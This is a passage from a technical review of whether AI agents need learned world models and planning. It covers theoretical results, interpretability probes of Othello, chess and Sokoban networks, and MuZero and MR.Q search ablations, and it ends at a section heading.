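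The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross a wet patch of floor, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and then succeed in at most r of its next ten attempts to cross, or turn right now and then succeed in more than r. The robot can't influence whether an attempt succeeds, so only its first turn affects its chance of meeting the goal.

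| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The observer raises r one step at a time and sees the robot switch from right to left at 7. A perfect robot would switch there only if the probability of crossing were between about 0.64 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole dynamics model. The estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. With a δ of 0.4, it could still turn right when r is 7, because 38% is more than 60% of 62%.

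The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal is to be across the patch after the next action, driving forward is the best choice whether it works 70% or 30% of the time, as long as no other action is more likely to work. The robot's choice therefore shows which action is best but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind could have a policy compatible with any value of P. The exception depends on how distant the agent's goals are, not on how far ahead it searches, so it doesn't cover an agent that looks one step ahead but pursues distant rewards by using a perfect value function.

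### What the theorem leaves open

Two robots could always make the same choices, one by searching ahead with an explicit model and the other by looking up the answer in an enormous table. An observer would recover the same model from both. Richens and colleagues say clearly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore can't show that world models matter more than planning. It links success at longer goals to more accurate models, but that success could come from searching when the agent acts, from amortised planning or from a mixture.

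The theorem implies that no amount of search can make up for not knowing the dynamics, at least for an agent with deep and varied goals. But an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly will also fail if it can't use that knowledge to make good choices. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent might have learned a model but plan too badly to meet their assumptions, in which case their procedure could underestimate what it knows.

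The theorem also makes the strict definition of a world model less restrictive than it seemed. An agent that stores perfect action values for a single task has no dynamics model. But if it stored them for a sufficient range of deep goals, its choices would be enough to work out the environment's dynamics, even though no part of it predicts anything.

This bears on the best-known argument against world models, Rodney Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" (1991), which proposed that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from agents that continually sense and act, without learning explicit representations of the world. An agent that can look again has little need to remember how things are, so the world serves as its own best model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of agents trained without a model has largely supported Brooks. Their theorem implies that a general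 agent must learn the dynamics of its environment, but it is consistent with the claim that the agent can do without an *explicit* model. An agent can observe the current state of the world, but it can't observe the results of an action before taking it. Brooks's position seems strongest for tasks in which each action soon succeeds or fails, where the theorem doesn't require a model either.

Claims that a good controller must contain a model go back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and colleagues object that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the controller must follow a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state.

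Several papers from 2026 test how far the newer result extends. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, although random agents need a δ below one half. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that a single failure rate applies to all goals. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses actions using only the current state and goal, then for any δ below 1 the agent does worse than δ allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one. The paper instead offers guarantees for individual transitions, so an agent can have an accurate model of the few steps its tasks depend on and a poor model of everything else. The paper's test needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge only where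 someone already knows the answer.

In practice the procedure seems to work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Richens and colleagues tried it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate given by the formula. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks is enough to imply that an agent keeps a predictive internal state.

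### Decoding a board and changing it

The theorem treats the agent as a black box, but researchers can also inspect a network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes an input. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the world from these numbers. If a probe can predict the pallet's location from the warehouse robot's activations, those activations contain information about where the pallet is.

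A probe may be able to read the pallet's position from the activations even if the robot doesn't use it. The position might be a by-product, while the robot steers by the shelf labels. A flexible probe might also compute the position itself from raw inputs that pass through the network. To rule this out, researchers compare the result with that of a probe trained on an untrained network. To show that the network uses the information, they have to change the activations to encode a different position and check whether the robot steers around that position instead.

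In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues' probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations, but only if the probes were non-linear, which raised the suspicion that the probes were computing part of the board state themselves.

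Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this suspicion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Once they relabelled the squares this way, a simple linear probe was enough to read the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that such a probe works even on a network with a single layer.

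*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simple intervention in which researchers push the activations for an empty square in the direction that stands for the current player's disc. The network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

This is strong evidence of encoding. The network also has to apply the rules for flipping discs, which are a kind of dynamics model, but only to moves already made. Predicting a legal move doesn't require looking ahead, and none of these experiments shows the network doing so.

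### The taxi networks' street map

Legal moves and successful probes can both be misleading evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no model of the board.

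They therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to networks that give directions in Manhattan, including the one from the example of patchwork, corner-by-corner guesses. Each network was given a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north, north-east", and learned to predict the next turn. One trained on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. The main test compared two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any turns that can follow one route can also follow the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 respectively, out of a possible 1. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and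 others that would have needed flyovers. The Othello network trained on championship games did similarly badly, while one trained on synthetic games did well.

The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) measured how much of the map they could find inside the networks. The last two columns of the table give the share of intersections they could decode with at least 90% accuracy and how often they could decode where a street leads.

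| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced | Intersections decoded | Streets decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The random-walk network did contain an accurate map, and Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that the network uses it. They edited the network's activations to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and edits that encoded random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

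This network gets lost because it loses track of its position. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its latent space, so their descriptions overlap. When a ride is already long but still far from its destination, a situation very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network may act as if it were somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. In this report's terms, the encoding failed even though the dynamics model was good. Vafa and colleagues had inferred from bad behaviour that the map was bad, but the behaviour couldn't show which component was at fault.

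Their diagnosis holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest routes, which are also the two that do very badly when forced to take detours. Both learned from the output of a route-planning algorithm, so they are examples of amortised planning. The shortest-route network gives the best directions, finding the true shortest route 97% of the time, but has learned very little of the map. The random walks contained no planning, but they showed the network what follows an unhelpful turn, which shortest routes rarely do. The random-walk network also had about 30 times as many training routes as the shortest-route network. Data volume probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since the network trained on altered lengths had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and did no better. Copying a planner's answers seems to be a poor way to learn a world model,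 which matters as soon as the task changes.

A better map does not always produce better driving. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller network on random walks with the added objective of predicting its own next internal state. The share of streets they could decode rose from 82% to 95%, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The better dynamics model may have helped little because the main weakness was elsewhere.

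All three of the original networks also have what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the random-walk network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. The compass resembles a crude value function, and following it isn't planning. The inspection found no sign that the network compares routes.

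### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have found that a chess network represents more than the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, run without its usual search. To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

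Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original one. If the network depends on what it has stored at that square, the copying should lower the probability it gives the right move. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an average effect equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

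The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

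Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Planning, as defined here, requires that comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence of it. Cruz found that the network considers several possible lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

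The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer and the final output didn't. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles too, but the last layers replaced the solution, usually a sacrifice, with a safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

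These failures help explain what ordinary search adds to a network that already looks ahead. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own value function rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that compared the two positions would have corrected nearly all of the mistakes without any new knowledge of chess.

### Plans in an agent trained without a model

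Leela's policy learned from games in which a search chose the moves, so perhaps unsurprisingly, it picked up some look-ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned from rewards alone, without examples from a search. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Agents of this type rival MuZero at Sokoban, although they have no explicit world model.

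Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes the agent dropped a path that led nowhere and formed another. The plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

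To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to encode the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits. Edits meant to make it push a box along the long route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

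Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans was mostly a set of examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same type. They found 59 channels (layers of numbers laid out like the grid) that store planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The weights that connect the path channels encode how each move changes a position, and the network applies them repeatedly to extend a path square by square. Walls produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.

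So the same weights serve as part of a dynamics model and as the step that builds the plan. This makes it hard to say which contributed more to the agent's performance, because researchers can't improve or remove one without changing the other. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. This change could count as a better model or as deeper planning.

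Sokoban probably makes such plans unusually easy to learn and find, because the network's layout matches the grid and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What "search-free" describes

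Researchers call a chess network search-free when no program outside the network tries out moves and compares the results. The term doesn't describe what the network computes between seeing the board and choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues inspected a Leela network and point out that the transformer Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's values has a similar design and strength, so it may have learned look-ahead too. "Model-free" similarly describes how engineers built and trained the Sokoban agent, not what the agent learned.

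These findings weaken the case for the strong claim, which rested largely on such networks. If a chess network compares possible futures internally, it is searching with little compute rather than doing without search. The Othello and taxi networks fit the strong claim better, since nobody has found planning in them, but they perform much easier tasks.

Internal search is also far more limited than external search. Leela's policy network passes every position through the same 15 layers, so it can't do more computation on a difficult one. The Sokoban agent can, because it runs its layers again at every step. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, letting such an agent process the first observation ten times raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. External search added more than 400 Elo points to the AlphaZero and Leela networks in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, so any look-ahead they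 had learned didn't make it redundant.

It is unclear how much of Leela's strength comes from looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely to matter, only 2.5% of those they started with. In most ordinary positions, recognising a good move may be enough. To find out, researchers would have to disable the look-ahead mechanism for whole games without damaging the network's knowledge of chess, and measure how many Elo points it loses.

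## Experiments that switch planning on and off in reinforcement learning

Inspecting a network can show that it looks ahead, but not how much worse it would perform without looking ahead. When the search is separate from the network, researchers can switch it off and measure the difference. They have done this most thoroughly with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learns the model it uses for search.

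### How MuZero learns and searches

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which has three learned functions: an encoder, a dynamics model that predicts the reward and the next internal state, and a prediction function that gives a policy and a value for any internal state.

MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined states one at a time. Each addition is called a simulation. A simulation starts from the current state and moves through the tree, at each state following the action with the highest total of

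Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the earlier simulations that took this action, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of simulations that took it, N is the number that took any action from this state, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an action that no earlier one has taken, the dynamics model predicts the resulting state. MuZero adds that state to the tree and uses its value to update the averages along the path.

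Suppose the warehouse robot has run 16 simulations from its current position. Its policy gives going straight a probability of 0.6, turning left 0.3 and turning right 0.1. Twelve simulations went straight and averaged 0.5, three went left and averaged 0.6, and one went right and scored 0.2. The totals are 0.73, 0.98 and 0.45, so the next simulation goes left. After the last simulation, the robot picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on how many simulations took each one.

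MuZero trains on stretches of its own past play. It encodes the starting point of each stretch and runs the dynamics model forward five steps, using the actions it actually took. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the rewards it received and the policy matches the share of search simulations given to each action. The value is trained to match the final result in board games, or, in video games, the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

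MuZero uses search to compute training targets for its policy and value function, to select actions when generating training data, and to select actions after training.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. But the benefit of extra search after training varied. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero with a perfect model, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also did well there with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

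### Separating the three jobs of search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning in MuZero by turning search on for some of its uses and off for others. The eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, Minipacman (a smaller Pacman game with randomly generated mazes), Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, and three tasks with simulated bodies. In these three, a cheetah has to run, a humanoid has to stand up, and a double pendulum called Acrobot has to swing up and balance. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

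| Version | Search supplies training targets | Search gathers training data | Search chooses actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Targets only | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data only | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Targets and data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between the first version and the last, and search at test time accounts for fewer than ten. The one-step version still does some planning, because it uses its model to compare immediate actions when it computes training targets. It also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the other versions learned to predict five. Gains over the one-step version therefore reflect both deeper search and a dynamics model trained to predict further ahead.

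The medians also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Targets only | Data only | Targets and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| Cheetah | 89% | 76% | 95% |
| Humanoid | 77% | 86% | 88% |
| Hero | 92% | 109% | 100% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46% | 58% | 93% |
| Minipacman | 68% | 105% | 97% |
| Sokoban | 69% | 0% | 88% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 49% | 35% | 56% |

An agent that gathered data with a full search but learned from one-step targets solved no Sokoban puzzles, though the same setup beat the full MuZero in Hero and Minipacman.

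Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. In Go, search raised the win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, from 40% to 72%. Sokoban arguably belongs on the list too, because search raised the share of levels solved from 85% to 97%, which eliminated four fifths of the failures. The Acrobot result is harder to interpret. Without search, the agent drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and an occasional wrong push could matter a lot when balancing a pendulum. Some of the difference in performance may come from that randomness rather than from a lack of foresight.

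### Shallow trees, repeated many times

The same researchers varied how deep the search tree could grow during training, from one step to no limit, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They then tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two-step trees were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees did help in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, most consistently in Go, but they hurt in Minipacman.

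The search budget, meaning the number of simulations per decision during training, mattered more than search depth. It had a strong effect in every task, although too many simulations made many of the agents worse. In every task except Go, agents did equally well whether the search compared alternatives throughout the tree or only at the first step and then followed the policy, so in those tasks they seem to have learned mostly from carefully comparing their immediate options.

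Training with two-step searches can teach an agent about consequences much further ahead, so the tasks may still need more than two steps of foresight. Each round of training builds the search results into the policy and the value function, and the next searches start from those improved estimates. The effects of a distant reward can therefore spread two steps further back each round. After ten rounds, a two-step search could in principle reflect consequences 20 steps away. The training targets for the value function also included real rewards from at least ten steps ahead in every task except Go, which used a related method. Learning from shallow searches in this way is another example of amortised planning.

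In Sokoban, the dynamics model was a recurrent network. Other researchers later found internal plans in closely related networks, so a search with a shallow tree may have drawn on deeper planning inside the model.

### Why an exhaustive search failed

Errors in the learned dynamics model do not seem to be the main thing that limited search at test time, because a perfect model helped little. Hamrick and colleagues let the trained agents search with the real game simulator, using up to 625 simulations per decision, though they did not run this test on Go. The median improvement over the normal agent was only about two percentage points. With the learned model, 625 simulations made the agents 4.7 points worse. Ms. Pacman was an exception, since its score more than doubled with the simulator, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent couldn't tell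 from the screen.

Breadth-first search did far worse, and performance collapsed with any amount of it, even with the simulator. This search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy, and picks the action that leads to the highest value. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five simulations are enough to see the exact result of each action and choose the one the value function rates highest. An agent that did this played much worse than one that followed its policy without searching.

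The simulator makes no errors, so the fault must lie in the value function. It was trained on states the agent reached while playing sensibly, which rarely included the results of actions the policy avoids, such as pushing a box into a corner. Its estimates for those results are less reliable, and a search that picks the highest estimate favors the ones that are too high. Suppose the good move is worth 0.9 and the other four are worth 0.5. If the value function is right about the good move but has an independent 20% chance of overrating each of the others by 0.5, the chance that at least one bad move looks best is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

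Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids this problem because the P in its formula steers simulations away from actions to which the policy gives low probability. It also averages values, whereas the breadth-first version took the maximum.

The learned dynamics model has a similar weakness, in that its errors are larger for action sequences the agent is less likely to choose. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained dozens of MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward that the model predicted for every short sequence of actions with the true total. Without the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

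That test was harsh because it also replaced the value function with random play inside the model for up to 128 steps, though the model had been trained on at most ten. Still, He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by providing a better representation from which to predict values and actions, and that planning with it does little to improve the policy.

### New mazes and new levels

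An agent that has practised a task for millions of steps may have little to gain from search. Planning might help more in an unfamiliar situation, where its learned policy no longer picks good actions. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on mazes they had never seen.

With the learned model, search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and performance began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. But the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes. In Bertsekas's example of the cart on a tilting floor, two steps of search almost fully made up for an outdated value function. That function still had the right general shape, whereas a value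 function learned from five mazes may be badly wrong in a sixth.

The researchers describe the result as a puzzle. Search that depends on the policy and the value function won't work well in a new situation unless they generalise to it, but if they do, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring the model and the search separately. It used Procgen, 16 video games that can generate endless new levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. The baseline used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, and otherwise resembled MuZero as closely as possible.

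| Agent | Score on new levels (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a five-step model | 0.45 |
| MuZero, which adds search | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to reconstruct the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to pick out which later screen follows from the present one | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict its own future internal states | 0.64 |

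The additional training objectives in the last three rows are forms of self-supervision, in which an agent learns from its observations without needing rewards. Of the 0.28-point difference between the first and last rows, 0.23 came from learning a model and improving it, and 0.05 from search. This supports the weak form of the claim more directly than Hamrick's results do, and under the strict definition of a world model. However, search might have added more if introduced after the model was already good. Most results also rest on only three training runs per agent.

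The improvement seems to have come from both encoding and prediction. Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn internal states back into pictures. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's states held the player's exact position only for the present moment, while the agent that had learned to reconstruct the screen still held it in states predicted several steps ahead. Plain MuZero, trained only on rewards, values and policies, had apparently failed to capture details that mattered for the task.

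The benefit of self-supervision also depended on how many levels the agents practised on. It barely helped with ten levels but improved scores considerably with 100 or more. A researcher who tested it only on a single unchanging game could easily have missed the benefit.

None of this carried over well to new tasks. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns skills such as picking up or pushing objects. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded 77% of the time on those but only 18% of the time on new ones, compared with 56% and 11% for Q-learning. Training MuZero to reconstruct the screen as well raised its success rate on new tasks by less than a percentage point. The new tasks had the same physics but different rewards, which an agent would have to discover even if its dynamics model were perfect.

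### Adding search to an agent that does well without it

Hamrick's team removed search from an agent designed around it. In 2026, Chang and colleagues instead added search to MR.Q, an agent introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025). MR.Q learns to predict its next internal state and the reward, but only because this gives it internal representations that make values easy to estimate. The original agent never uses these predictions to look ahead.

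TD-MPC2, a leading agent that uses search, has a similar design and training objectives. It looks three steps ahead. In each of six rounds, it scores 512 action sequences, most of them random variations and a few proposed by its policy, and uses the 64 best to decide where to sample in the next round.

Chang's team gave MR.Q exactly the same search. They then compared both agents with and without it on 17 tasks in which simulated bodies such as dogs, humanoids and one-legged hoppers have to stand, walk or run. Twelve came from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from a collection called Gym. On the Control Suite tasks, search improved TD-MPC2 in 11 cases out of 12 and made MR.Q worse in all 12. When the humanoid had to stand, MR.Q's score fell from 868 to 111 out of 1,000, while TD-MPC2 gained 234 points. (On the Gym tasks, search hurt both agents in four cases out of five.)

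Prediction errors don't explain the difference. MR.Q's dynamics model had the smaller error on 13 of the 17 tasks. The comparison is rough because each error is measured in the agent's own latent space, although the researchers altered MR.Q's encoder to put the errors on the same scale.

| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
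| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q (search and ten value functions) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

These scores are averages over more than 50 tasks. On Gym, a score of 1 matches an older algorithm called TD3, and the other scores are points divided by 1,000. Plain search more than halved MR.Q's Gym score, but it helped on tasks where a humanoid also has hands to control.

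### How search inflates value estimates

Chang's explanation is overestimation bias, a tendency for learned values to be too high. It builds up as follows.

MR.Q and TD-MPC2 both train their value function to match the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Both calculate that value as if the policy will choose the agent's next action. This causes little trouble if the policy does choose the actions, because the training data then contain many examples of what happens when the agent follows it.

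When search chooses the actions instead, the data come from the search's choices. The value targets are still computed using the policy's choices, which the agent now seldom tries, so the value function has to extrapolate. It overestimates the value of some of these actions, and the policy learns to prefer them because it is trained to maximise estimated value. If the agent tried them, the lower returns would correct the estimates, but the search keeps choosing other actions.

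The errors then spread, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents use, an overestimate of 1 point at every step can eventually add up to about 100 points. The search also uses the same value function to score the end of each imagined sequence, so it favours sequences that end in overrated states.

To check this, the researchers compared the agents' value estimates with the rewards the agents later earned. When MR.Q collected data with search instead of its policy, it began to overestimate values in nearly every task. Search improved MR.Q only in the task where it overestimated least, and TD-MPC2 overestimated most in tasks where search made its performance worse.

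Running a search for every target would be one remedy, but it would require 256 searches per training update. Other researchers have trained the policy to imitate the search. Chang's team argues that the search's choices change too quickly during training to be a good example for the policy to copy. However, BMPC, an agent that does imitate search, scored 0.86 on the Control Suite, higher than any of the team's agents. MuZero should suffer less from the mismatch, since its policy learns to copy the search and its value targets draw on search results.

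The paper's own version, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and when scoring imagined sequences. For familiar actions the ten estimates are close, so taking the lowest changes little. For unfamiliar actions they differ more, and the lowest is probably not too high. Suppose the search compares ten unfamiliar actions, and each value function is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one, independently of the others. With one value function, at least one action will almost certainly be overrated. The chance is still 94% with the lower of two estimates, which MR.Q already used in its targets, but only about 1% with the lowest of ten. In practice the protection is weaker, because the ten functions learn from the same data and share some of their errors.

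Using the lowest of ten value estimates was enough to make search useful on some tasks. MRS.Q scored 0.58 on the humanoid tasks with hands, where MR.Q scored 0.31 without search and 0.38 with it. With only two value functions, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.40 on these tasks and by 0.63 on Gym. Using the lowest of ten also slightly improved TD-MPC2 on all four sets of tasks. On the Control Suite, however, MRS.Q still did a little worse than the original MR.Q, which doesn't search.

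These experiments changed the search and the evaluation but left the dynamics model nearly the same, so under the strict definition they don't show the value of a better world model. Better evaluation turned search from a handicap into an advantage, which qualifies the lesson from the error bounds that better evaluation makes deeper search less useful. The bounds treat the value function's error as given, but in these agents the search increased that error. Chang's comparisons also include no agent with ten value functions and no search, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on search.

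### Teacher or aid

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, studied an agent from the Dreamer family that searches only during training, looking eight steps ahead to help choose the actions that produce its training data. They tested the policy without search. On three delicate robot-arm tasks (inserting, assembling and disassembling objects), the original agent succeeded 8% of the time. When the agent followed every plan the search proposed during training, the final policy succeeded 32% of the time.

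The full method reached 53% success by following plans more selectively. Before following a plan, the agent simulates both the plan and the actions its policy would take, several times each. It follows the plan only if the predicted advantage is more than twice the typical variation among simulations of the policy's actions. Otherwise it follows the policy. The method also rewards exploration early in training, but exploration bonuses without search left success at 6% to 8%. Search can evidently help train a policy even when the agent doesn't follow every plan.

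The case for search at the moment of choice is narrower and depends on how much computation it takes. MRS.Q took 53 hours to train on one Gym task, compared with 10 hours for MR.Q, and most of the extra time went on search. Both agents had the same number of practice steps, so the comparison controls for data but not computation. MRS.Q also searches during both training and testing, so it is impossible to tell which use produced its gains.

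The benchmarks may understate the value of planning. Hamrick's team suspected that many popular ones, perhaps even Sokoban, don't really test an agent's ability to reason ahead. In the tasks with simulated bodies, three steps cover a fraction of a second, and many of these tasks give frequent rewards, so a value function can learn quickly whether a posture is promising. Results on such tasks can show that running or standing doesn't require deep search, but they are little evidence about tasks like the maze of one-way aisles, where nothing reveals a mistake until many steps later. Of Hamrick's eight tasks, Sokoban and Go are most like that maze. In both, deeper trees produced better policies, and search at test time improved on the learned policy.

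## Planning inside learned models of images and physical tasks

MuZero and MR.Q learn from rewards, so a task with different rewards generally requires more training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants agents that learn how the world works from observation and can then plan towards any goal someone gives them. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta after 12 years to start AMI, a company that builds world models, because he doesn't think large language models will lead to real intelligence. His argument against relying on language models doesn't imply that planning is unimportant.

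LeCun wants both a world model and a planner. In the position paper that sets out his design, LeCun (2022) asks how machines could learn to "reason, predict, and plan at multiple time horizons". In slides for a later talk, LeCun (2023) divides an agent into modules. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts future states, a cost module rates them by "discomfort", and an actor finds the best sequence of actions. These modules correspond to encoding, the dynamics model, evaluation and search.

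### Predicting descriptions instead of pictures

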